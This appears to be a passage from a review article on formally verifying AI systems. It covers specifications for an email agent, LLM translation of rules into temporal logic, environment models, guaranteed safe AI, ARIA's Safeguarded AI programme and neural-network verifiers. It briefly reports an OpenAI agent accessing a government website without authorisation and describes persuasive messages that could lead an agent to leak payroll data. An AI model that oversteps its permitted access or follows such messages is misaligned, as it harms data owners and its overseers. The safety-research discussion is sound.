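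The method does apply to parts of the agent's work. Seshia and colleagues also allow engineers to specify any subsystem they can describe precisely. If the agent can pay for things, engineers can require □(spent_today ≤ 500), which constrains its behaviour without referring to the network.

### What can be stated about a language model

Several kinds of property can be stated precisely for a language model. The table lists them by how close they are to what people care about, from furthest to closest, with the goal itself in the last row.

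| Property | Example for the email agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | Every command it issues is grammatical | The command deletes the wrong folder |
| Local robustness | Replacing a word with a listed synonym does not change its decision | The decision was wrong to begin with |
| Bound on the probability of a listed output | For a given set of prompts, it prints a certain password in fewer than one reply in a million | It prints the password backwards, which is not on the list |
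| Permission rule | It never attaches a payroll file to a message that leaves the company | It types the salaries into the message |
| Factual or moral correctness | Its replies are true and harm nobody | Nobody has a formula for this |

Grammatical form is weak evidence that a formula is correct. Schön and colleagues built a small translator that can produce only grammatical formulas, yet between 5% and 34% of its formulas were wrong, depending on the test. Specifying local robustness requires deciding which changes to the input should be harmless, which is hard for text. "Do not pay" and "do now pay" differ by one letter, but the agent should treat them as opposites.

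Permission rules rank higher because they concern what the agent does to the world, and ordinary software can enforce them. But they cover only the routes to harm that somebody thought of. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more broadly that no verified property of a single model can settle whether AI is safe, because harm also comes from the interaction of many people and systems.

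### Prohibitions, mined rules and automatic translation

Defenders of specification can reply that a complete definition of harm is unnecessary. Engineers prohibited one kind of event for the warehouse robot without defining harm, and a long list of such prohibitions might be enough for an agent. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this idea to a language model that chooses driving actions. It checks the model's choices against formal traffic rules, including the German distance rule, rather than relying on the model to interpret the rules from its prompt. The driver is a general learned model, but the specification is available because the task is driving.

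*The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts fixed specifications as safety measures for tools, but not as a solution for autonomous systems. A fixed list of rules allows a fixed range of behaviour, and a system that optimises hard enough may find harmful behaviour within that range. The paper attributes this problem to the list being closed, not to the aim of alignment. Developers can add a rule against typing salaries into a message after the agent does so, but they then have to repeat the proof, and the first case of each new harm still gets through.

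Developers could also derive rules from data, which is called specification mining. A program searches records of past behaviour for patterns that always held. If the warehouse robot never exceeded 1 m/s within three metres of a person, the program outputs □(d < 3 → v ≤ 1). Seshia and colleagues suggest mining for learned components, where they think a "likely specification" is good enough to guide testing. Mining is riskier as a source of final requirements, because records show what happened rather than what should have happened. If a human assistant never emailed the tax office in a year of records, the program could produce a rule that forbids emailing it.

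Automatic translation has made the most measurable progress. Schön and colleagues tested language models on three sets of instructions and counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. On 599 commands for a mine rover, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 97.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.2%. On 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects, they scored 91.0% and 88.5%. On sentences that needed more deeply nested formulas, their scores fell to 74.0% and 73.3%. Even at the highest of these scores, people would still have a lot of checking to do. If each rule in a 50-rule specification has a 97.2% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 24%.

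Rules about permission seem particularly hard to formalize. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six somewhat older models 15 requirements from real software documents. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. One requirement allowed manual override except under two special conditions, and the models got it right only 17% of the time. A typical wrong answer amounted to "always, if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which forbids nothing when one of the conditions does hold. An email agent would need many rules of this form. For example, "If the recipient works here, the agent may send the file" does not forbid sending it to outsiders, though it looks as if it does.

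*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) extends the translation of text into formulas from short instructions to Virginia's traffic code. The program produces four candidate formulas, searches for runs on which they disagree, and asks a language model which of those runs the text allows. It then revises the formulas. On a benchmark of robot instructions, it scored 87.8%, and 96.4% after the researchers removed or reworded ambiguous items. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" may or may not forbid an earlier visit to B, so no translator can reliably choose the intended meaning.

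The benchmark's instructions averaged 9 words, while the 108 sections of the traffic code averaged 273. Before any revision, the four candidates were equivalent for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25% of the laws. There were no reference formulas for the laws, so human raters looked at one violation of each final formula and judged whether it also broke the law. It did in 89 of 106 cases (84%). This test can catch a formula that forbids too much but not one that forbids too little. In one formula that Saha and colleagues present as a success, "eventually" stands for "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". A driver who dawdles before making the required manoeuvre would satisfy the formula but break the law.

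Software can catch some bad translations without human help, but it misses most of them. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a model on requirements from 13 fields, from aerospace to finance. The model produced well-formed output 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas matched the intended meaning. The model is small and the test set is hard, so the low score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The result about checking is more general. Automatic checks rejected ungrammatical formulas, contradictions and formulas that are true of every run, but they missed 71.6% of the errors because they cannot detect a sensible formula with the wrong meaning.

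A perfect translator could turn the email agent's rule about confidential information into □(send ∧ confidential → entitled), but someone would still have to supply the missing definitions, such as which messages count as confidential.

### Young's argument that harm cannot be fully specified

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no such effort can be complete. If something outside a specification determines what counts as harm, the specification cannot fully capture harm. A shorter paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), states the result in terms of information theory. O is the truth about whether something is harmful, and I is the AI's specification. The entropy H(O) measures the initial uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem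 is that if H(O) > 0, then I(O; I) < H(O), so some uncertainty remains.

Young derives this from the data processing inequality, which holds that processing data cannot add information about its source, and from the premise that harm is external to the specification. The inequality alone implies only "at most", not "less than". For example, if O is the result of a fair coin toss and I is an exact record of it, then H(O) and I(O; I) are both one bit. The strict result also requires that some uncertainty about O remain once the specification is known, and this premise is close to the conclusion itself.

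That premise is plausible for harm. For example, whether telling a manager that an employee is looking for another job is harmful depends on circumstances that no rule-writer can list in advance. But the premise is an assumption about harm, and information theory does not prove it. The argument also assumes that O has a definite probability distribution. Großmann doubts that human values are stable enough to specify at all, and if that is right, Young's entropy may not be well defined.

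An incomplete specification can still be safe. Suppose one message in every 100 is harmful, and a filter blocks it along with four harmless ones. No harmful message gets through, but the filter's verdict removes only about 55% of the uncertainty about whether a message is harmful, because four out of five blocked messages are harmless. A filter that blocks everything removes none of the uncertainty and also lets no harmful message through, although blocking a warning can itself cause harm. Young proposes measuring alignment by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), which here is the share of the uncertainty about harm (O) that the filter's verdict (I) removes. This ratio measures how well a specification tracks harm, not how much harm it allows.

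The warehouse requirement depends on the same kind of over-approximation. It forbids many harmless movements to exclude the dangerous ones, and it works because engineers know a robot rarely injures anyone from half a metre away. For the email agent, a set of messages broad enough to include every harmful one might include nearly all messages. Young's alternative is to limit an AI's speed, force and reach in hardware, whatever its software does. This suits the warehouse robot well, but the email agent has no speed or force to limit, only its reach, such as the accounts it can open.

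*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result. Under explicit conditions, a safe reward function (a formula that scores outcomes) must contain a minimum amount of information about what people really value. One condition is that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing one outcome's value reveals nothing about another's. Human values are much more regular than that. For example, someone who minds losing one contract will probably mind losing the next, and a short rule can cover both.

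Training data may also be an easy source of much of the information. In a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post about similar lower bounds, one participant argued that the bounds apply however a system obtains the information. Another replied that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Language models seem to have learned a great deal about what people regard as confidential or harmful, but that knowledge is in their weights, and verification requires a formula. Developers could let a second model decide when "confidential" is true. They could then prove that the agent never sends a message that the second model labels confidential to anyone not entitled to it. Like the proofs about a rational agent's beliefs, this proof would leave open whether the label is correct.

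## Modelling the world the system acts in

A requirement such as "never touch a person while moving" is about events in the world, so proving that a system meets it requires an environment model, a mathematical description of everything outside the system that affects whether the requirement holds. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee satisfied by a model also holds for the real system if the assumptions linking the model to the system and its surroundings are true. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on machines that combine software with physical processes. Those papers were often vague about their assumptions about sensors and rarely spelled out what they assumed about neural networks.

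### Bounds, probabilities and restricted conditions

The braking proof used a worst-case model, in which a person could move in any way at speeds up to V. Such a model needs only a limit that people cannot exceed, not data on how they usually behave.

This model makes the robot cautious. With V at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, a robot driving at 2 m/s has to be more than 3.03 metres from the nearest worker before it can accelerate. Raising V to 8 m/s to allow for running increases the distance to about 10.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse the robot would hardly ever move. If the engineers keep the 3.03-metre rule but put 8 m/s in the model, the verifier may return a counterexample in which a worker goes instantly from standing still to a sprint. Nobody can do that, but an engineer has to examine the counterexample to find out that it is a false alarm.

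Engineers can reduce false alarms by adding assumptions about the system's environment, and software can help find these assumptions. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) presents a method that learns conditions on a system's inputs under which the system meets its requirement. The method has to balance how many real situations a condition covers against how likely the proof is to be right, since a wider condition may include inputs that make the system fail.

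Another way to avoid planning for a sprint is to use probabilities. Suppose records from the warehouse show that a worker near the robot moves faster than 3 m/s in one encounter in 100,000. With V set to 3 m/s, the robot must keep about 4.8 metres away. At 2,000 encounters a day, the proof's assumption that workers move no faster than V would fail about once every 50 days, though few of those failures would end in a collision.

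This figure is only as reliable as the records. A year of records without a fire alarm, for example, doesn't show that everyone runs at once when one goes off. Seshia and colleagues make a similar point about learned models of human drivers, whose accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on which features of driving the designer chose to include. *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* combines data with bounds. Its algorithm learns a cautious limit on what others will do that holds with high probability, and refines the limit whenever verification fails. One test used recorded human driving to verify a lane change.

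People may also change their behaviour in response to the machine. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn that a self-driving car's safety record might no longer predict its future safety if other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

Engineers can also restrict where the machine works. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions they designed it for, such as roads, weather and speeds. The warehouse robot's domain might be a dry, well-lit aisle with no forklifts, where staff have agreed not to run. With V at 2 m/s, the robot needs only about 3.6 metres. The site's managers must then make sure the assumption holds, whereas before the engineers had to find a limit that held without anyone enforcing it.

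A machine restricted to dry floors is less useful because it has to stay idle whenever the floor is wet. It also needs to detect when it has left its domain and have a safe way to respond. A robot can stop in the aisle, but a car that meets fog on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a full set of rules inside the domain and a smaller core of safety rules outside it, with a backup system to ensure the car follows the core rules.

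### Introspective environment modelling

All of these methods require engineers to know what belongs in the model. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) separates three kinds of ignorance. Engineers may know the relevant variables and equations but not the value of some parameter, such as the floor's friction. They may know the variables but not how they change, as with a pedestrian who could turn either way. Or they may not know which objects and variables matter. The household robot that pulled a pitcher off a table by a lamp cord is an example of the last kind, because a model that only bounds the speed of people leaves out the cord.

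Seshia proposes that engineers start from the machine and its requirement, and compute the conditions that the surroundings must meet for the requirement to hold. The machine then checks during operation that those conditions are met. Formally, S is the system, Φ the requirement and Σ the set of readings that the sensors could physically produce. The task is to find an assumption Ψ such that S satisfies Ψ → Φ in every environment consistent with Σ.

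Ψ may refer only to the machine's own state, sensor readings and outputs, so nobody has to list everything in the world. The machine must be able to evaluate Ψ quickly, ideally with a fixed amount of time and memory no matter how long it runs. Ψ must also fail well before Φ does, to leave time for a response. It should be as weak as possible, so that the machine does not stop when it could have continued.

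In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 m/s past a slow queue in the next lane, and any of the queueing cars might pull out. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars are 2 metres wide, which leaves a metre between two cars that keep to the middle of their lanes. The self-driving car needs 40 metres to stop, and Seshia allows it 2 seconds. A queueing car that drifts sideways at less than 0.5 m/s cannot close the gap in that time. The nearest car may drift at up to 1 m/s, presumably because the self-driving car gets past it sooner. Cars beyond the braking distance do not matter yet. The assumption is therefore

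v_A < 1 ∧ v_B < 0.5,

where v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds of the two nearest cars. A laser scanner can measure both, and the car repeats the check every few milliseconds.

However, 2 seconds is too short, because a car covers 40 metres in that time only if it does not slow down. Braking steadily to a stop over that distance takes 4 seconds, so the limit on v_B might have to be as low as 0.25 m/s. Seshia calls this manual reasoning tedious even for such a small example and wants algorithms to do it.

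The requirement also has to change, because "never touch anything" covers objects that the car has not detected and so cannot monitor. Seshia instead requires that, for the next few seconds, the car touch nothing its sensors currently detect. Meeting this requirement guarantees that the car touches nothing in those seconds only if the sensors cover the whole scene, as the example assumes. If a child were hidden behind a parked van, the proof would not apply, even though Ψ would still hold.

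Researchers have used similar methods on robots. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a simulated service robot. Its designers proved passive safety under stated assumptions, then used a monitor to check those assumptions while the robot ran. The robot stayed safe in more situations than the original assumptions covered.

Learning makes the method harder to apply, even to a machine with a narrow task. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers systems in which a neural network estimates the machine's position or surroundings for a conventional controller. The researchers first check that the controller is safe if those estimates are perfect, then compute the weakest assumption about the estimates under which it remains safe. They could not prove that the network satisfies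 this assumption, because the network is too complex and the sensor and the random conditions around it are hard to model mathematically, so they check the network's outputs during operation instead.

### Surroundings without a speed limit

A worst-case model of the email agent's inputs is easy to write, because any text may arrive at any time. But no counterpart of V limits how persuasive a message can be. If some wording would make the agent forward the payroll file, the model includes that wording, and it is a real counterexample.

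The agent's effects are harder to model than a robot's. Suppose the agent tells a caller's assistant that its user will be abroad next week. The reply may help someone arrange a meeting or a burglary, depending on what the recipient believes, wants and passes on to others. If the model allows recipients to do anything, almost every message leads to harm in some run, so the verifier rejects it. If the model allows only reasonable actions, someone has to define "reasonable" mathematically. A robot's designers avoid this choice because the robot's braking distance does not depend on people's intentions.

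Probabilities are less useful when the environment includes adversaries. Workers rarely study a robot to find the speed that makes it fail, but attackers can try one message after another and see how the agent responds. A past rate of one malicious message in 100,000 is a poor guide to the future rate once somebody finds wording that works and sends it to every agent of the same type.

Other people's software is also part of the agent's surroundings. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, referred in October 2026 to an OpenAI agent that had accessed information on an Australian government website without authorisation. A complete model of that agent's surroundings would have had to include the website, which the agent's developers did not run. An agent may also send a series of ordinary requests that triggers a bug in somebody's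 database, and a model cannot include a bug that nobody knows about.

Introspective modelling helps with some of this. The agent's software can check whether a message came from the company's own server or whether a file has changed since yesterday, but it cannot observe whether a recipient will misuse a reply. Even if the misuse becomes visible later, the agent has already sent the reply, so Ψ fails too late.

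The environment is easier to model when the agent's domain is restricted. If the agent may only read invoices from 40 known suppliers and enter amounts in a ledger, engineers can list nearly everything that matters, but the agent is no longer general. A hand-written agent with access to the whole internet would have the same unbounded environment as a learned one, so the difficulty of modelling it comes from generality, not learning.

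### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof to systems that operate in such surroundings. Their "guaranteed safe AI" is a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. These components correspond to E, Φ and the verifier in earlier work. The definition explicitly leaves open how developers build the AI itself, so it can be a black box.

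Verification must produce a quantitative guarantee, either a proof that the system always meets the specification or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. When neither is possible, an estimate of that limit may be acceptable, provided it converges on the correct value as the verifier uses more computing power. The world model should include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them.

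Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models in levels by how much safety each would provide if developers succeeded in building it. The examples in the table apply these levels to the two imagined systems.

| Level | World model | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | An email agent trained on past messages |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts how recipients will react |
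| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Software that proposes models of office communication |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that experts have fully audited | A model of warehouse traffic that safety engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Braking equations derived from mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A rule about the form of the output alone |

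A single system can combine several levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of society. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check them all. For the warehouse robot, that set is "any movement up to V". The email agent needs a set wide enough to include what people actually do but narrow enough that the agent can still send some messages, and the paper does not give one.

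The framework also allows for mistakes in the model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it for n steps in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the robot makes ten decisions a second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps and the guaranteed probability is only about 75%. The real figure is probably much higher, because most errors in the model would not cause an accident, but this calculation does not prove it.

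Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trusted backup system if they appear. Developers could also approve a system for a limited time, which shortens the period the proof has to cover.

### Provable contracts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AGI so that it provably satisfies human requirements. They argue that no other path guarantees safe and controlled AGI.

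*Provably safe systems* proposes an approach that relies on secure hardware. It defines a provable contract as hardware that controls an action by checking whether the action complies with a formal specification. This generalises the "smart contracts" of blockchains to drones, robots, computer chips and chemical synthesis. A provable meta-contract controls how people create and update other contracts, much as a constitution constrains laws. Computers would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and specifications would be stricter where the risk is greater.

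If code must come with a proof that it is safe, no one has to trust the AI that writes it. Finding a proof can be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. A drone's hardware could block any flight program that lacks a valid proof that the drone will stay out of a forbidden zone, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The paper's early targets are narrower than its claim about AGI. In a blog post about the paper, Stephen Downes quotes a passage that places many "easier and very well-specified challenges", including provable cybersecurity and secure infrastructure, before a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro later presented provable contracts as a replacement for regulation by legal liability, which an AGI could evade by hiding its origins.

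A contract constrains only the equipment it is built into. It cannot stop an AI from persuading a person to act or from using an older machine that lacks the new hardware. The claim that this approach is the only path to a guarantee therefore depends on how much of the world's dangerous equipment people would replace.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, turned the idea of guaranteed safe AI into a programme. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verifying "gatekeepers". Many of the applications involved physical systems. The University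 of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine research teams, one of which planned to use learned controllers to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

ARIA has since ended its search for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. General models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, as *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second call for physical applications, although the existing projects continued to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

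In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks what they build.

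ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, not to a failure to model the physical world. Still, the new focus makes the modelling easier. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall. For a firewall, "an attacker may send any data at all" is a usable worst-case bound because the firewall can reject most of that data. Ammann cites as a precedent an earlier US military programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

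ARIA is funding a common mathematical language for describing software, physical processes and neural networks. The language is meant to handle both probabilities and uncertainty that cannot be expressed as a probability. Ammann lists epidemics, weather and supply chains among the things it might describe. For scientific models of this kind, Ammann expects that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is correct.

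### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI and provable contracts argue that neither will give strong guarantees against the worst threats in the near term. Their premise is that proofs are about symbols, and the world is not made of symbols. No drone comes with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. The critics take this as evidence that producing one is impractical.

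Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Their proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis of those failures attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

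This premise is true of every robot, and researchers who verify robots accept it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to the claim that proofs are pointless, but with it they concede that the guarantee is conditional.

On Tegmark and Omohundro's approach, few current machines have such proofs because engineers did not design them to be verifiable, and a method does not have to work on every possible design. This argument is strongest for robots, locks and chips, because their builders can choose simple parts and leave wide margins. It is weaker for language models, because their usefulness comes from abilities that no one knows how to write as simple code.

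The critics' next premise is that the most serious threats involve biology and human minds, which are too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Misinformation is even harder to model, because a chatbot's answer may end up in a speech or a private letter, so the modeller cannot know whose mind to include.

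Dalrymple, Omohundro and colleagues answer that the best current theories of physics are probably completely accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate. A proof also doesn't have to simulate everything. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. The weight therefore stays within √(2E/k) of its resting position, however long it oscillates.

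Knowing the laws of physics helps with machines that engineers design around quantities such as energy. But the fundamental laws alone do not give engineers a model they can use. To model a tyre's grip, for example, they fit purpose-made formulas to measurements rather than calculate it from particle physics. The gap between known laws and usable models is wider for a general AI, since nobody knows of a quantity like energy that limits, for example, how far a rumour spreads.

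The critics' remaining premise is that data are missing, since even a perfect set of equations must start from the present state of the body or society being modelled. In 2024, researchers published a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer these facts from observations and to treat the remaining uncertainty conservatively. This plan is reasonable for one molecule with a wide safety margin, but it is much less developed for the state of a society. Separately, the critics doubt that AI will supply the missing models in time.

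Defenders say that the critics attack a broader proposal than the one on offer, and DNA synthesis is the clearest case. A machine could refuse to make any pathogen on a known list, or make only sequences that a safety committee has approved with a digital signature, without predicting what every sequence would do to a human body. For the signature rule, the requirement would be □(synthesise → signed). Because the committee would judge harm, the world model would have to cover the machine's hardware and cryptography but no biology.

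Both sides can cite the same paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. It mentions synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which is the narrow version. It also describes an AI agent that verifies, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. This check needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and the critics' objection applies to it in full. The dispute here is only partly about general AI, since the narrow version prevents any user, human or artificial, from misusing a particular machine but would not make an AI's advice about biology safe.

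Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, raises a related objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem into the world model without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk still recommends formal verification as one method among several.

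Moving a problem can be worthwhile if doing so makes it smaller. The braking proof replaced a question about every possible journey with a few measurements of brakes, delays and walking speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess, which fit on a page, with a program that plays chess well. A world model may likewise be much simpler than the AI that acts in the world. This is plausible for a robot in an aisle, but the email agent's world model would have to include the people who read its messages.

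Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model may be unreadable to people, and it only has to be good enough for one plan to work, with room to correct mistakes along the way. A verifier needs a model accurate enough for every plan the AI might choose.

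## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A trained neural network is a file of numbers and a fixed list of arithmetic steps. Engineers know both exactly, so a verifier can work on the network itself instead of a rough description of it. When verifying a robot, by contrast, they can only estimate things like how fast a nearby worker might run. Verifying a network is still difficult because even a small one can respond to its inputs in too many ways to check one at a time.

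A network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

### Bounds and splits in a network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two neurons and one output:

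h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation handles all possible inputs together by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The neurons h₁ and h₂ then each lie between 0 and 1, so the output y lies between 0 and 2. This range is an over-approximation, too wide to prove the property. For y to reach 2, x₁ − x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the ranges do not record that the two neurons depend on the same difference.

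Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is zero and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. On a larger network, the verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the case in two and tries again on each half. It also searches for counterexamples. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, it would find x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which give y = 1.

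Better bounds reduce the need to split. When the input z of a ReLU neuron is between −1 and 1, its output is never above the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x₁ and x₂ cancel out, which gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. Some tools use zonotopes for the same purpose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several directions. Neurons can share a direction, so a zonotope also captures how their values move together.

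Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough. Let z be x₁ − x₂ again, and change the output to ReLU(z) − 2 × ReLU(z − 0.5). The largest possible output is 0.5, at z = 0.5. The best straight-line bounds prove only that the output is at most 0.75, because the line above the first neuron's output is too high in the middle of the range. If the verifier splits the range at z = 0 and bounds each half separately, the bound drops to 0.5.

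### How many cases there can be

Suppose a larger network contains n copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own pair of inputs, and adds up their outputs. The total cannot exceed n. A verifier that uses only ranges must split every pair to prove this, because each pair it leaves unsplit adds 1 to the bound. Each split doubles the number of cases, so n pairs produce 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 pairs.

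The copies in this example do not affect one another, so a verifier could check them separately in 2n cases, and straight-line bounds need no splits at all. But neurons in real networks do affect one another, and nobody knows a shortcut that works on every network. The lecture slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* note that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A method that quickly decided whether any such network has a counterexample would also quickly solve many other hard problems.

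Proving properties of a ReLU network is NP-hard because ReLU neurons can encode logic. Consider the statement "a or b or not c", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. A list of such statements becomes a layer of neurons whose outputs sum to zero only when every statement is true. Finding values that make them all true is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Two more neurons for each letter can rule out in-between values such as a half.

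Katz's team tested its method on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. The designers of ACAS Xu had trained 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter between aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. Each neuron can be on or off, so a network has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. The team wrote ten properties, one of which is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

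The same checks are now routine. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In 2026, three tools completed all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check, and the best tool took about two seconds for many of them. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Even if every property holds, whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move after each advisory.

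NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### What the best tools can prove

The competition gives every tool the same set of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 there were 3,618 instances on 553 networks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing if it gave no answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that each of the 30 groups of instances, called benchmarks, counted equally.

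α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the 2026 competition against 12 other tools. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). In the main part of the competition, it correctly answered 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won in 2025, when seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

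Splitting seems to account for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and computes straight-line bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the difference.

Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 correct answers (92%). Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

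These error counts matter because a verifier is itself a program and can contain bugs even when its method is sound. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A clean record therefore means only that nobody found an error. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

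### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances that α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
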